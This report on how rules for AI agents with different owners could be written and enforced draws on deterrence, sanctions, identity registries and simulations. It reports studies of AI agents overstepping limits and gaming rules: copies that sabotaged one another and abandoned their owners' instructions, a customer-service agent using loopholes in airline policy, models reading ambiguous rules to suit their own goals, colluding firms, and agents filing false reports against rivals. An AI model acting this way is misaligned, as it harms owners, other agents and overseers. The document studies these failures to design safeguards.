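The merge queue and clinic tests each had a good compromise for the agents to find. Anthropic also tested a case without one. It told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same Python program on a shared server, each in a different language. None knew about the others at the start.

Over four hours, the agents came to believe that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed each other's programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

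In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the programming languages. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their owners' instructions. This was peaceful, but the agent working in Rust had planned to propose seemingly neutral tests that would probably favour Rust. The owners had not agreed to settle the matter by any contest.

Anthropic did not test a written rule here. An order of priority would help only if it came from the owners or someone with authority over the server, because the agents' instructions don't specify which language should take priority. A more useful rule would require an agent that discovers a conflicting assignment to stop, leave the other agent's work alone and ask the people in charge. Agents that reached a truce often did this eventually, after cleaning up the damage. The rule could prevent the hours of sabotage, although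 it would not settle which language to use.

### How far the results reach

Paliskara and colleagues simulated the agents' owners with scripts or other Claude models, so the results cannot show how people would react to an agent that gave way on their behalf. While developing the clinic scenarios, the researchers also kept those that a single Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well, which may exaggerate the advantage of having a single coordinator.

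The remedies also had an advantage, because Paliskara and colleagues wrote them after studying how the teams failed and then tested them in the same scenarios. The clinic procedure, for instance, forbids the excuses that agents had been using. Anyone writing a general rulebook would have to do so before seeing most of the situations it covers. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) proposes searching automatically for a ranked set of plain-language rules that keeps a simulated society stable. That could produce better rules than guesswork, but they might fit the simulation as closely as the remedies fit their test scenarios.

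The largest gap in the evidence is about agents from different developers. Paliskara and colleagues made each team from copies of a single model, and they tried the remedies only on the two Claude models. Their agents had different owners but were not fully independently built.

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested both mixed and single-model teams in a survival game. The agents explore, mine and fight, and some tasks require several of them to act at the same moment or in quick succession. Six mixed teams, five of which combined different families of models, scored on average 3.3 points lower on coordination than single-model teams, though they mostly did better on the rest of the game. This difference is sizeable because the best single-model team earned only 17.5% of the available coordination reward in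 the hardest version.

The same study gives some support for writing rules down. A team running Google's Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward with only the basic rules of the game, and 8.8% when it also had the rules for joint tasks and reminders at the relevant moments. But the added text explained how joint tasks work and did not tell agents how to treat one another.

The simulated kitchen described earlier showed that mixing models does not always do harm. *Consilience* (2026) tested groups that had to pool private evidence and found that mixed groups could match strong groups of one model. But the results depended heavily on which models were in the group, and giving the same four models different pieces of the evidence could change the score considerably.

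Neither of these studies of mixed groups gave the agents both rival owners and a shared rule of conduct. The merge queue results suggest that this combination is worth testing. Telling the last agent in line to withdraw helped Sonnet 5 but seems to have hurt Opus 5, even though both models come from the same developer.

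## What makes a rule enforceable when the agents have different owners?

A rule is enforceable when an owner can expect to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Someone therefore has to notice the act, recognise it as a breach, trace it to an agent and its owner, and impose a penalty the owner cares about. Tracing and punishing are especially hard when agents have different owners, because no single company can correct them all.

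### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose an agent can gain 10 by breaking a rule, and its owner must pay 50 if the breach comes to light. The owner does better to comply as long as

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that a breach leads to the penalty, *S* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain. Here *p* must be above 10/50, or 20%.

That chance depends on every step before the penalty. If people notice 60% of breaches, recognise 60% of those as breaches, and trace 60% of those to whoever is responsible, then *p* is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and the penalty is just large enough to deter. If they can trace only half of the breaches they recognise, *p* falls to 18% and breaking the rule is worth the risk.

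A bigger penalty can make up for poor detection, but only if the owner cannot escape it. Suppose the owner can abandon the agent's identity and set up a new one for 5. The owner can then lose at most 5, so a breach that gains 10 still leaves it 5 ahead, even if detection is certain. Raising the fine from 50 to 5,000 makes no difference. A deposit of 50 that the owner forfeits along with the identity would deter the breach again, and so would a reliable way to bill the owner.

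Penalizing innocent agents also weakens deterrence, whether the penalty comes from a mistake or a rival's false report. If an agent that complies still has a 10% chance of a fine, complying costs its owner 5 on average. The chance of a fine for a real breach must then exceed 30% instead of 20% to deter it.

### Diplomats who could ignore their tickets

New York's treatment of diplomats' cars shows what happens when only the penalty is missing. The police ticketed the cars, and special plates identified them, but diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make the owners pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats ran up over 150,000 unpaid parking tickets, worth more than $18 million. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared the records of 149 countries' missions to the United Nations before and after the city found a penalty that worked.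 These are five of them:

| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, 1997–2002 | The same, 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Norway | 0 | 0 |

The diplomats worked in the same part of the same city and faced no penalty for unpaid tickets, but those from countries that rank as more corrupt generally left more of them unpaid. A change from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer unpaid tickets.

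In autumn 2002, New York City won the right to remove diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and it immediately used this power against 30 countries. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. Fisman and Miguel found that total tickets, including paid ones, fell by over 90%, so most diplomats had changed how they parked rather than just starting to pay. A country's corruption score predicted its tickets about as well after the change as before. Culture therefore helps explain which diplomats broke the rule, but the sanction had the larger effect.

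What Fisman and Miguel call culture may itself include sanctions. An earlier version of their study, *Cultures of Corruption* (2006), notes that diplomats from some countries may have feared embarrassment in the press at home. Parking violations also fell by roughly 80% for a while after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the rules had not changed. Fear of police harassment or bad publicity is one possible reason.

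Restraint also wore off, since diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed. It is unclear whose wore off fastest, because the 2006 version found the steepest rise among diplomats from high-corruption countries and the 2007 version found it among those from low-corruption countries.

Some developers' agents may likewise follow a rule that carries no penalty, but a few owners can cause much of the harm. The nine diplomats at Kuwait's mission together left about 2,200 tickets unpaid each year.

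### Punishment by the other agents

Where no city hall exists, agents might punish one another. Suppose the two boats on the lake meet year after year. Each fishes lightly until the other takes a heavy catch, and from then on it fishes heavily for good. A boat that keeps to light catches earns 4 a year. A boat that cheats earns 5 once and 3 a year afterwards. If *d* is the chance each year that the boats will meet again the next, keeping the rule is worth at least as much as cheating when

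4 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + 3*d* / (1 − *d*)

which works out as *d* ≥ ½. The threat is therefore enough if another meeting is at least as likely as not.

The threat of retaliation is much weaker among strangers, who may never meet again. It also works badly in a fishery with a hundred boats, because a crew that retaliates by fishing heavily hurts 98 innocent crews as well as the cheat. A punishment aimed only at the cheat avoids this, but it leaves the punisher worse off, so punishing becomes a social dilemma of its own in which each crew would rather leave the job to another.

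In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that groups get their members to punish cheats through a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. He tested the idea in a simulation of 20 agents. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the cheating can punish it, which takes 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. Agents differ in how readily they cheat and how readily they punish, and successful strategies spread. Without the metanorm, agents do better by not punishing, so punishment dies out and cheating takes over. Under the metanorm, an agent that sees cheating and does nothing risks losing 9 points as well. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm against cheating took hold every time.

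Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once cheating is rare, agents cheat only when nobody is likely to see. An agent that sees the cheating and doesn't punish it is also unlikely to be seen, so agents become less willing to punish and cheating returns. Raising the gain from cheating from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost every run, because agents cheated often enough that failures to punish were seen.

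Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results. But the model depends on very heavy punishment, since an agent could in principle be punished up to 342 times in a single round for not punishing others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the severity of that punishment and the loss to the agent imposing it to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly.

A rulebook that relies on agents to police each other could decay in the same way during a long period without breaches. The operator of a shared codebase could guard against this by occasionally staging a breach and checking which agents report it.

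### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

For punishment to enforce a rule, the agents also have to agree on what to punish. Suppose an agent books ten restaurant tables and cancels nine of them an hour before dinner. If half the restaurants in town consider this abuse and refuse its bookings, but the other half consider it normal, the agent will book with the others. The restaurants that refused lose a customer without deterring the cancellations.

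Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed a theory of this problem with the political scientist Barry Weingast. They try to explain what gets ordinary people to punish, and to punish the same conduct, whereas most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. If people do punish the same conduct, compliance follows. By punishment they mean anything that makes conduct costly, including criticism and refusal to deal. In their account, a group needs an institution that sorts conduct into punishable and not punishable, but it doesn't need a police force. If a restaurant sees that last-minute cancellation is classed as punishable, it can turn away an agent that cancels late and expect other restaurants to do the same.

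This works only if the group relies on a single classification that is clear, stable, general and neutral. Legal philosophers list much the same qualities under the rule of law. Hadfield and Weingast want these qualities because, without them, nobody can predict what others will punish.

Hadfield argues that AI agents will also need such institutions, in a form that software can read and at a speed that suits it. The agents should be able to notice a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust. Unlike a fixed list of rules, such an institution could rule on conduct that a rulebook's writers never imagined. The theory is weaker on why anyone would take on the burden of punishing. One suggestion is that people do it to show that they still support the order and to keep it from collapsing. An owner who pays for every step an agent takes may prefer to leave the punishing to others.

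### Rules that an agent cannot break

Regimentation, in which the environment makes a forbidden act impossible, avoids most of these difficulties because nobody has to trace the culprit or set a fine. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the "electronic institutions" that computer scientists built in the early 2000s. One of these systems, AMELI, stood between the agents and handled every exchange according to the institution's rules. An auction house built this way could discard any bid that arrived after the close, whatever the bidder's reasons. The checkout block described earlier, which made shopping agents read their messages first, worked the same way.

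*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tests how well such a barrier holds when the agents behind it change. In its simulated mining settlement, a central ledger checks every attempted act against the settlement's actual state and refuses invalid ones, giving a reason. The researchers disabled parts of the agents' decision-making, replaced it with a language model, and fed some agents a falsehood. Groups that believed the falsehood each wasted about 900 actions, and the ledger refused all 5,455 resulting invalid attempts. These results show that the ledger stops confused agents, but no agent tried to get around it, so they don't show whether it would stop one that did.

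Regimentation also needs someone who controls the environment, and a forbidden act that a computer can recognise. For example, software can block an edit to a locked file. In a market, each firm's order may be lawful even when the pattern over many rounds is collusive, so rules about patterns can't be enforced this way and need sanctions instead.

### An enforced ban on collusion

Pierucci and colleagues combine the two methods. They start from a distinction by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm states who must do what, and when, while a rule adds an "or else", the penalty for not complying. A prompt that forbids collusion is only a norm, and Pierucci and colleagues argue that an agent may override it when the agent has something to gain.

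One proposal is a "governance graph", a public chart of the standings an agent can have and the evidence that moves it from one to another. In one version, the standings are active, warned, fined and suspended, and agents that improve can return to active. Agents can read the rules in a published file. One program, the Oracle, looks for breaches in public data, and another, the Controller, applies the penalties and logs them. Fines are sanctions, while suspension is regimentation, because a suspended agent cannot act at all.

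Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated market in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. In each round, two firms run by separate language models decided how much of two goods to produce, and total output set the prices. The firms could not talk to each other. Earlier research had found that such firms tend to divide the market, with each making mostly one good and facing little competition in it.

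The researchers ran the firms 90 times under each of three conditions: no rule, a ban on collusion written into the prompt, and the governance graph. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on the firm's record. The researchers scored from 0 to 4 how far the firms had divided the market, compared with what competing firms would do in equilibrium.

| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Enforced ban |
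|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made hardly any difference on average. Pairs of firms running GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93), though this may be chance, with only 15 runs of each. The enforced ban improved (lowered) the score in all six combinations of models. Three of those combinations paired models from different developers, which is some evidence that one enforced rule can work across developers. All the models were small and fast, and newer models have since overtaken them.

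The fines did not deter the firms completely. The Controller issued 427 of them, nearly five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Firms under the graph also received a notice each round about their standing and how to recover it. No group received the notices without the fines, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

Another weakness is that the score measures specialisation and dominance, which the Oracle also checked for. A firm that learned to stay just below the Oracle's thresholds would improve its score even if customers gained little. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this.

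Both written rules and enforced ones work in some cases and fail in others. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave agents a confidential file that they could send to an outside specialist only with authorisation. Each version of the experiment had 384 trials.

| Version | Trials with a breach |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 |
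| Software guard that checks the file's original restriction | 0 |
| Software guard that checks the file's current label | 22 |

The weaker guard failed because an agent could sometimes change a file's label by converting the file to another form, and the guard then let the file through. A careful prompt therefore worked better than this badly designed guard.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain why a written rule worked in one and not in the other. Sending a file is a single act, so the agent can easily tell whether the rule forbids it. An agent that obeyed also gave up little, since it could ask for approval and earn 9 instead of 10. The firms had to give up profit in every round, and no single decision they made was clearly forbidden. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits the difference between the road and the lake.

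### Number plates for agents

In the simulated market, the Controller could always identify the firm it was fining, and neither firm could leave and return under another name. An agent on the open internet can do that, and agents have no general equivalent of a car's number plate or a driver's licence.

Even a system that can identify every agent can blame the wrong one. In Marsden and colleagues' settlement, saboteurs weakened the mine at night and parts of it collapsed days later. The tribunal investigating the cause searched closely for tool marks only when a collapse came as a surprise. At first the records showed only that a mine face was failing. The researchers then made each record keep the reading it had replaced, so the tribunal could see that a sound face had gone bad overnight. Out of 107 verdicts, those that blamed an innocent agent fell from 44 to 4, and correct ones rose from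 35 to 75. The other 28 stayed unexplained. Agents' logs should therefore keep earlier entries as well as the latest one.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) set out an identification scheme that came from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An owner would register an agent with an independent registry and receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a number plate, the identifier reveals little by itself, but someone the agent has harmed could ask the registry to trace it to a legally responsible person or company. "Pairwise" normally means that the agent shows a different identifier to each party it deals with, so two shops cannot combine their records on a customer. It also means that they cannot tell that the same agent cheated them both unless the registry links the two identifiers.

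The registry could also hold a profile of the agent, including the model it runs on, the tests that model has been through, and what the owner has authorised the agent to do. A shop could ignore all of it for a small sale, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular details before a large payment. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to how people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

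An agent's owner, unlike a car's, can copy it, split it into different versions or merge it with another. The scheme also has to cover agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. If a marketplace suspends an agent for flooding it with requests, but the suspension applies only to the original, the owner can start a thousand copies and continue. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want identifiers to record an agent's ancestry and authorisations, so that a sanction could also apply to its copies. Merging is harder to handle, because the new agent may descend from one with a clean record and one with a bad record, and someone must decide which record it inherits.

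The scheme could begin without new laws, as companies adopt existing technical standards. But an owner who plans to break the rules has no reason to register voluntarily. The identifiers would matter only if enough banks, marketplaces and websites refused to deal with agents that lack one. Owners who didn't register would then lose access to those services, a penalty that robots.txt doesn't impose.

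Tracing an agent to its owner is also of little use if the owner has no assets to seize. In August 2026, Argentina's Congress was considering a bill to grant legal personhood to companies run entirely by AI agents. Hadfield and colleagues see advantages in being able to sue such a company, but they warn that people could shift liability onto it. If an owner can put an agent in a company with only 5 in the bank, the penalty is again limited to 5.

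### Privacy, central power and cost

A registry that can trace any agent to its owner could also reveal much about what that owner buys, reads and asks for. People who use no agents may suffer too, if websites start making visitors prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible and leaving the sensitive part with a neutral third party, which would release it only through due legal process. This protects owners, but a court may take months to deal with a harm that an agent did in seconds. The quick penalty would therefore have to fall on the agent's identifier, and the claim for damages would come later.

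Enforcement also gives power to whoever carries it out. A marketplace that can fine and suspend agents may run agents of its own, and could be stricter with its competitors' agents. Having several registries would limit the power of each one, but owners could then choose the most lenient, and an owner banned by one could sign up with another. Registries could keep banned owners from signing up elsewhere by sharing their ban lists, though this would give owners somewhat less privacy.

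Checks also cost money and time. If verifying an agent costs a shop two cents and fraud by agents costs it only one cent per sale, the shop will skip the check, even though checking would also help protect other shops. This is why Hadfield and colleagues let the parties decide whether to verify and how much checking to do.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that as the number of agents grows, enforcing rules takes less work relative to testing whether every pair of agents behaves well together. There are 4,950 pairs to test for 100 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. An institution only has to establish once that its penalties make breaches unprofitable, and then monitor each agent. The argument holds if the gain from a breach stays the same as agents join. But on the lake, cheating became more profitable as boats joined, so a fine of 2 would deter two boats but not a hundred.

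## What happens when some agents exploit the rules?

Agents that exploit a rulebook can put the agents that follow it at a disadvantage, and they can use its enforcement system to get innocent agents punished. They do this in four main ways. Suppose the computing cluster adopts the rule that jobs with a deadline go first, and suspends any agent that another agent reports for breaking the rule. Rosa's job can wait until Friday, but her agent is trying to run it tonight.

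| Kind of exploitation | What Rosa's agent does |
|---|---|
| Open breach | Starts the job anyway |
| Taking advantage of agents known to comply | Asks for far more than it needs, knowing that the others will shrink their own jobs to make room |
| Obeying the letter against the purpose | Gets Rosa to set a deadline of midnight, then claims priority |
| Misusing the enforcement system | Reports Nadia's agent for inventing the Monday review |

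An open breach is the easiest of the four kinds to recognise. The remedies are those already described: a penalty that outweighs the gain, a barrier that blocks the act, or a rule that still works when a few agents ignore it. The other three kinds are harder to deal with because the exploiter may break no written rule, or may even seem to be helping to enforce one. A remedy for one kind can make another worse. For example, suspending agents quickly deters open breaches but makes a false report more valuable to the agent that files it.

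### Pushing in front of a machine that always waits

In the crossing game described earlier, if the machine always waits and the person always goes, the person earns 1 every time and the machine earns nothing. This is one of the game's two lopsided equilibria, and it lasts as long as the person is sure the machine will wait.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to study how this could affect streets. Pedestrians today usually yield to cars even where they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no such driver, so a pedestrian can stop it by stepping into the road if it has room to brake. In a summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball adds that cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and that self-driving cars could cut in front of one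 another, since the other car can be relied on to brake. Passengers would have slower journeys, which Millard-Ball, quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, compares to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

Some of this behaviour is just the use of a legal right, as when a pedestrian makes a car stop at a crosswalk. Stepping out in the middle of the block because the car is bound to brake is exploitation. Millard-Ball thinks planners could respond by fencing off the pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving pedestrians more of the street.

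*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) gives an example in which a pedestrian decides whether to cross in front of a car. Crossing safely has a payoff of 1, waiting has a payoff of −1, and a crash has a far lower one. With these payoffs, the pedestrian does better to cross only if the chance that the car will yield is above 99.8%. Human drivers may well yield less often than that, while a cautious automated car may yield more often.

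Şahin and colleagues then ran a virtual reality experiment in which 36 people delivered pizzas across a busy street. They could wait for a safe moment or cross illegally through a gap in the traffic. People crossed illegally more often when the car behind the gap was automated, largely because the risk was lower. The car being a machine had little to do with it. Formal rules and enforcement reduced illegal crossing in front of both kinds of car.

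Evidence from real roads is less clear. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's recordings to measure how much room drivers left when they changed lanes in front of another vehicle.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes recorded | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 metres | 9.57 metres |
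| Gaps under 10 metres | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers cutting in left less room in front of a Waymo than in front of a human-driven car, though they left very small gaps less often. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may be exploiting a car that will yield, while others may have learned that it brakes reliably and that a shorter gap is safe. Differences in speed may also explain the shorter gaps. Drivers who cut in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with about 4 km/h faster when the car behind was human-driven, and a car that is pulling away needs less room. The difference in gaps persisted when the researchers compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds, but they did not also match how much faster the driver cutting in was than the car behind.

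Only some people take advantage of cautious cars. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* found that aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated car than of a human driver, but that moderate and defensive drivers were not. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even when it is the Waymo's turn, because she knows it will stop. Passengers in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also complained that other vehicles cut off their robotaxis. But *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* found that pedestrians were mostly more cautious in front of automated vehicles than ordinary ones, and people who don't yet trust a machine to stop are unlikely to take advantage of it.

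### Making the machine less predictable

A car that yields to everyone may hardly move in a crowded street, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. One remedy is to keep a small chance that the car will not yield. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested this with a small self-driving vehicle and 27 volunteers, who each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle became more likely to slow down as it and the pedestrian got closer, but was never certain to. Pedestrians went first in 57% of conflicts and the vehicle in 43%.

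The experiment was much safer than a real street. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried a safety operator, and the volunteers behaved as if a collision were no worse than a three-second delay. The operator made three emergency stops, each because a volunteer was testing whether the operator would intervene. These volunteers were taking advantage of an operator who would always yield. Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle might deter people without threatening a collision, since people also dislike a vehicle coming uncomfortably close.

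Waymo has also made its cars less passive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupted traffic in San Francisco. One regular passenger now takes them downtown, where she used to find them too slow to get round obstacles. But at a four-way stop, one Waymo set off alongside another car instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A resident also told Bindley that a car had rolled through a stop, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. A developer that tries to protect its agents from exploiters may therefore produce agents that bend the rules themselves.

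AI agents can use remedies that don't require considerate agents to become aggressive and threaten a collision. A shared codebase could record which agent gave way last time and let that agent go first next time, so pushing in would bring no lasting gain. The file reservations described earlier would also stop an agent from pushing in.

### Obeying the wording and defeating the purpose

Claude Opus 4.5 exploited loopholes when Anthropic tested it as a customer service agent for a simulated airline. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, but Claude found two ways around it. It could cancel the booking and make a new one for the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that this was not a "modification". It could also upgrade the customer to a higher cabin, where the policy allowed changes, and then change the flight. The customer could then move back to the cheaper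 cabin.

Claude seems to have done this out of sympathy. When a customer needed to travel at a different time after a death in the family, Claude wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. People writing rulebooks for AI agents should therefore expect well-meaning agents to find loopholes too, since an agent trying hard to help its owner has good reason to look for them. Anthropic stopped the behaviour by stating that the policy was meant to prevent any route to a changed booking, including indirect ones.

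Stating the purpose may be less effective when an agent has something to gain by ignoring it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply with users' requests. A user then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. It gave away no more when it had 10,000 objects than when it had 10. Yet when the researchers asked what the user wanted, it correctly answered that the user wanted more than one.

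In another test, models had to apply an ambiguous tax rule. Suppose a special rate applies to anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". A client has donated to charity, but is unmarried and lives in New York. The rule has two possible readings:

- (lives in Texas and is married) or has donated: the rate applies.
- Lives in Texas and (is married or has donated): the rate does not apply.

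Choi and colleagues gave the models each problem twice, with the higher and lower rates swapped. A model that always preferred one reading would gain in one version and lose in the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B were among the models that tended to choose whichever reading served their goal. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, but the problem is unlikely to disappear as models improve, because exploiting a loophole takes some skill in reading rules.

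Brackets would settle what the tax rule means, but they wouldn't have helped the airline. Its policy clearly banned changes and did not cover cancelling and rebooking. To close a gap like that, a rulebook needs a stated purpose and someone with the authority to decide whether an agent has defeated that purpose.

### False reports against competitors

Exploiters can also misuse a system that relies on agents to report each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this in three simulated environments, each with written norms adapted from real ones.

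| Environment | What the agents compete for | Some of the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Votes from 64 simulated users on their advertisements | No deceptive claims, no discriminatory advertising |
| Chatbots | The preference of five simulated users, who compare two agents' answers | No harmful content, no breaches of privacy |
| Fishing | Fish from a lake that starts with 3,000 and restocks itself | Sustainable catches, honest reporting |

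Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds, with as many as 64 agents (20 in the fishing environment). Any agent could report another. At first, the system removed every reported agent, and removed agents earned nothing more.

Half the agents were bad. The researchers created some by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code. Earlier work had found that such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned the good agents on good advice and secure code, so that any difference would come from the quality of the data. They created other bad agents with prompts. The mildest prompt told an agent to win at all costs, and the most explicit told it to use false reports.

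The fine-tuned bad agents had instructions to follow the norms but broke them anyway, for example by inventing product features and user endorsements. They had received no training on reporting, yet most of their reports in the social media and chatbot environments were false. One agent reported a direct competitor, reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". In both environments, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

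In the fishing environment, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. An agent that fishes gains most from the removal of those taking the most fish, who are likely to be breaking the norms. An advertiser, by contrast, gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. But when the fishing agents were prompted to win at all costs, they filed so many false reports that most of the agents were removed within three rounds.

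False reports were about as common in large groups as in small ones. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same training. A few bad agents also sent private messages to threaten rivals or to ask other agents to report those rivals, so a platform that monitors only reports would miss some abuse.

### Keeping a record of each accuser

Ye and Steinhardt tested four remedies. Under "Checked", a small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions, and the system removes the agent only if the model confirms the breach. False accusers lose nothing and can try again in the next round. Under "Backfire", the system removes the accuser if the check rejects its report. This deters false reports, but an honest agent that files one mistaken report gets the same punishment as a persistent liar.

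The other two remedies, "RepVote" and "EscRepVote", give each agent a reputation for reliable reporting:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *P*)

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that checks have upheld, and *P* is a penalty for those they have rejected. A new agent has made no reports, so its reputation starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, the system adds the accuser's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score. It runs a check once that score reaches 2/3, so a single report from a new agent triggers one. After the check, the system updates the reputations of all the accusers and resets the suspicion score to zero.

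Under RepVote, each false report adds 1 to *P*, so an exploiter can file many false reports and still keep a good reputation by mixing in valid ones. Counting each false report three times makes this harder. EscRepVote also increases the penalty with each false report. The first adds 3, the second 6, the third 9, and so on, for a total of 45 after five. The table compares the three methods for an agent with five valid and five false reports.

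| How false reports count | Reputation | Reports at this reputation needed to trigger a check | Valid reports needed to offset five false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 7/13, or 0.54 | 2 | 10 |
| Triple | 7/23, or 0.30 | 3 | 30 |
| Triple and escalating | 7/53, or 0.13 | 6 | 90 |

Ye and Steinhardt then compared how readily each system removed agents that broke a norm with how readily it removed agents that never did. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The first three columns of scores are for fine-tuned bad agents. The last column gives each system's lowest score across 12 settings, which combine the three environments with four kinds of bad agent.

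| System | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

No system did best in every setting, but EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of them, because reports from unreliable agents rarely triggered a check. Backfire did best in all three environments when prompts explicitly told agents to file false reports, since those agents soon got themselves removed, but it did worse than chance among chatbots when the bad agents were fine-tuned. Platform operators who don't know what kind of exploiter to expect would be safer with EscRepVote.

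When an agent files false reports, EscRepVote gives its future reports less weight but never removes it for that alone. This protects honest agents that make mistakes, but it does little for any agent already removed because the check wrongly upheld a false report.

### Exploiters who adapt

The simulations divide agents sharply into good and bad, but real exploiters may be harder to tell apart from honest agents. An agent could report accurately for months while little was at stake, then file false reports on the few occasions when removing a rival would benefit it most. Under the formula, 90 accurate reports would let it file five false ones without its reputation falling below a newcomer's. Ye and Steinhardt analysed only accusers that act alone and file false reports at a steady rate, not those that adapt to their current reputation or work together.

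Escalation can also gradually lower an honest agent's reputation. Suppose the check rejects one in twenty of the agent's reports, because of mistakes by the agent or the checker. After 100 reports, the agent's reputation is 0.68, just enough to trigger a check on its own. After 400, it is 0.38, which is too low. The simulations were too short to show much of this effect. A permanent system would probably need to let old mistakes expire, but that would also help exploiters willing to wait.

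An agent can defeat the reputation system more directly by taking a new name. An accuser with a reputation of 7/53 can start again at 2/3, so its next false report counts five times as much. The simulated agents could not change names. A platform could start newcomers at a lower reputation, but a new agent that witnessed a real breach would then need others to support its report.

Exploiters might also attack the checker, a small language model that reads the accuser's written reason for the report, by writing a misleading reason. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could target the checker, but they did not test this. They used another language model to decide which agents had really broken a norm. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents, depending on the environment, and it missed violations more often than it flagged false ones.

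Removal was the only penalty in all of these systems. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future versions could instead suspend an agent for a time or limit how often it may act. These lighter penalties would do less harm when applied by mistake, but they would also deter exploiters less.

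## Who could write and revise a rulebook for AI agents?

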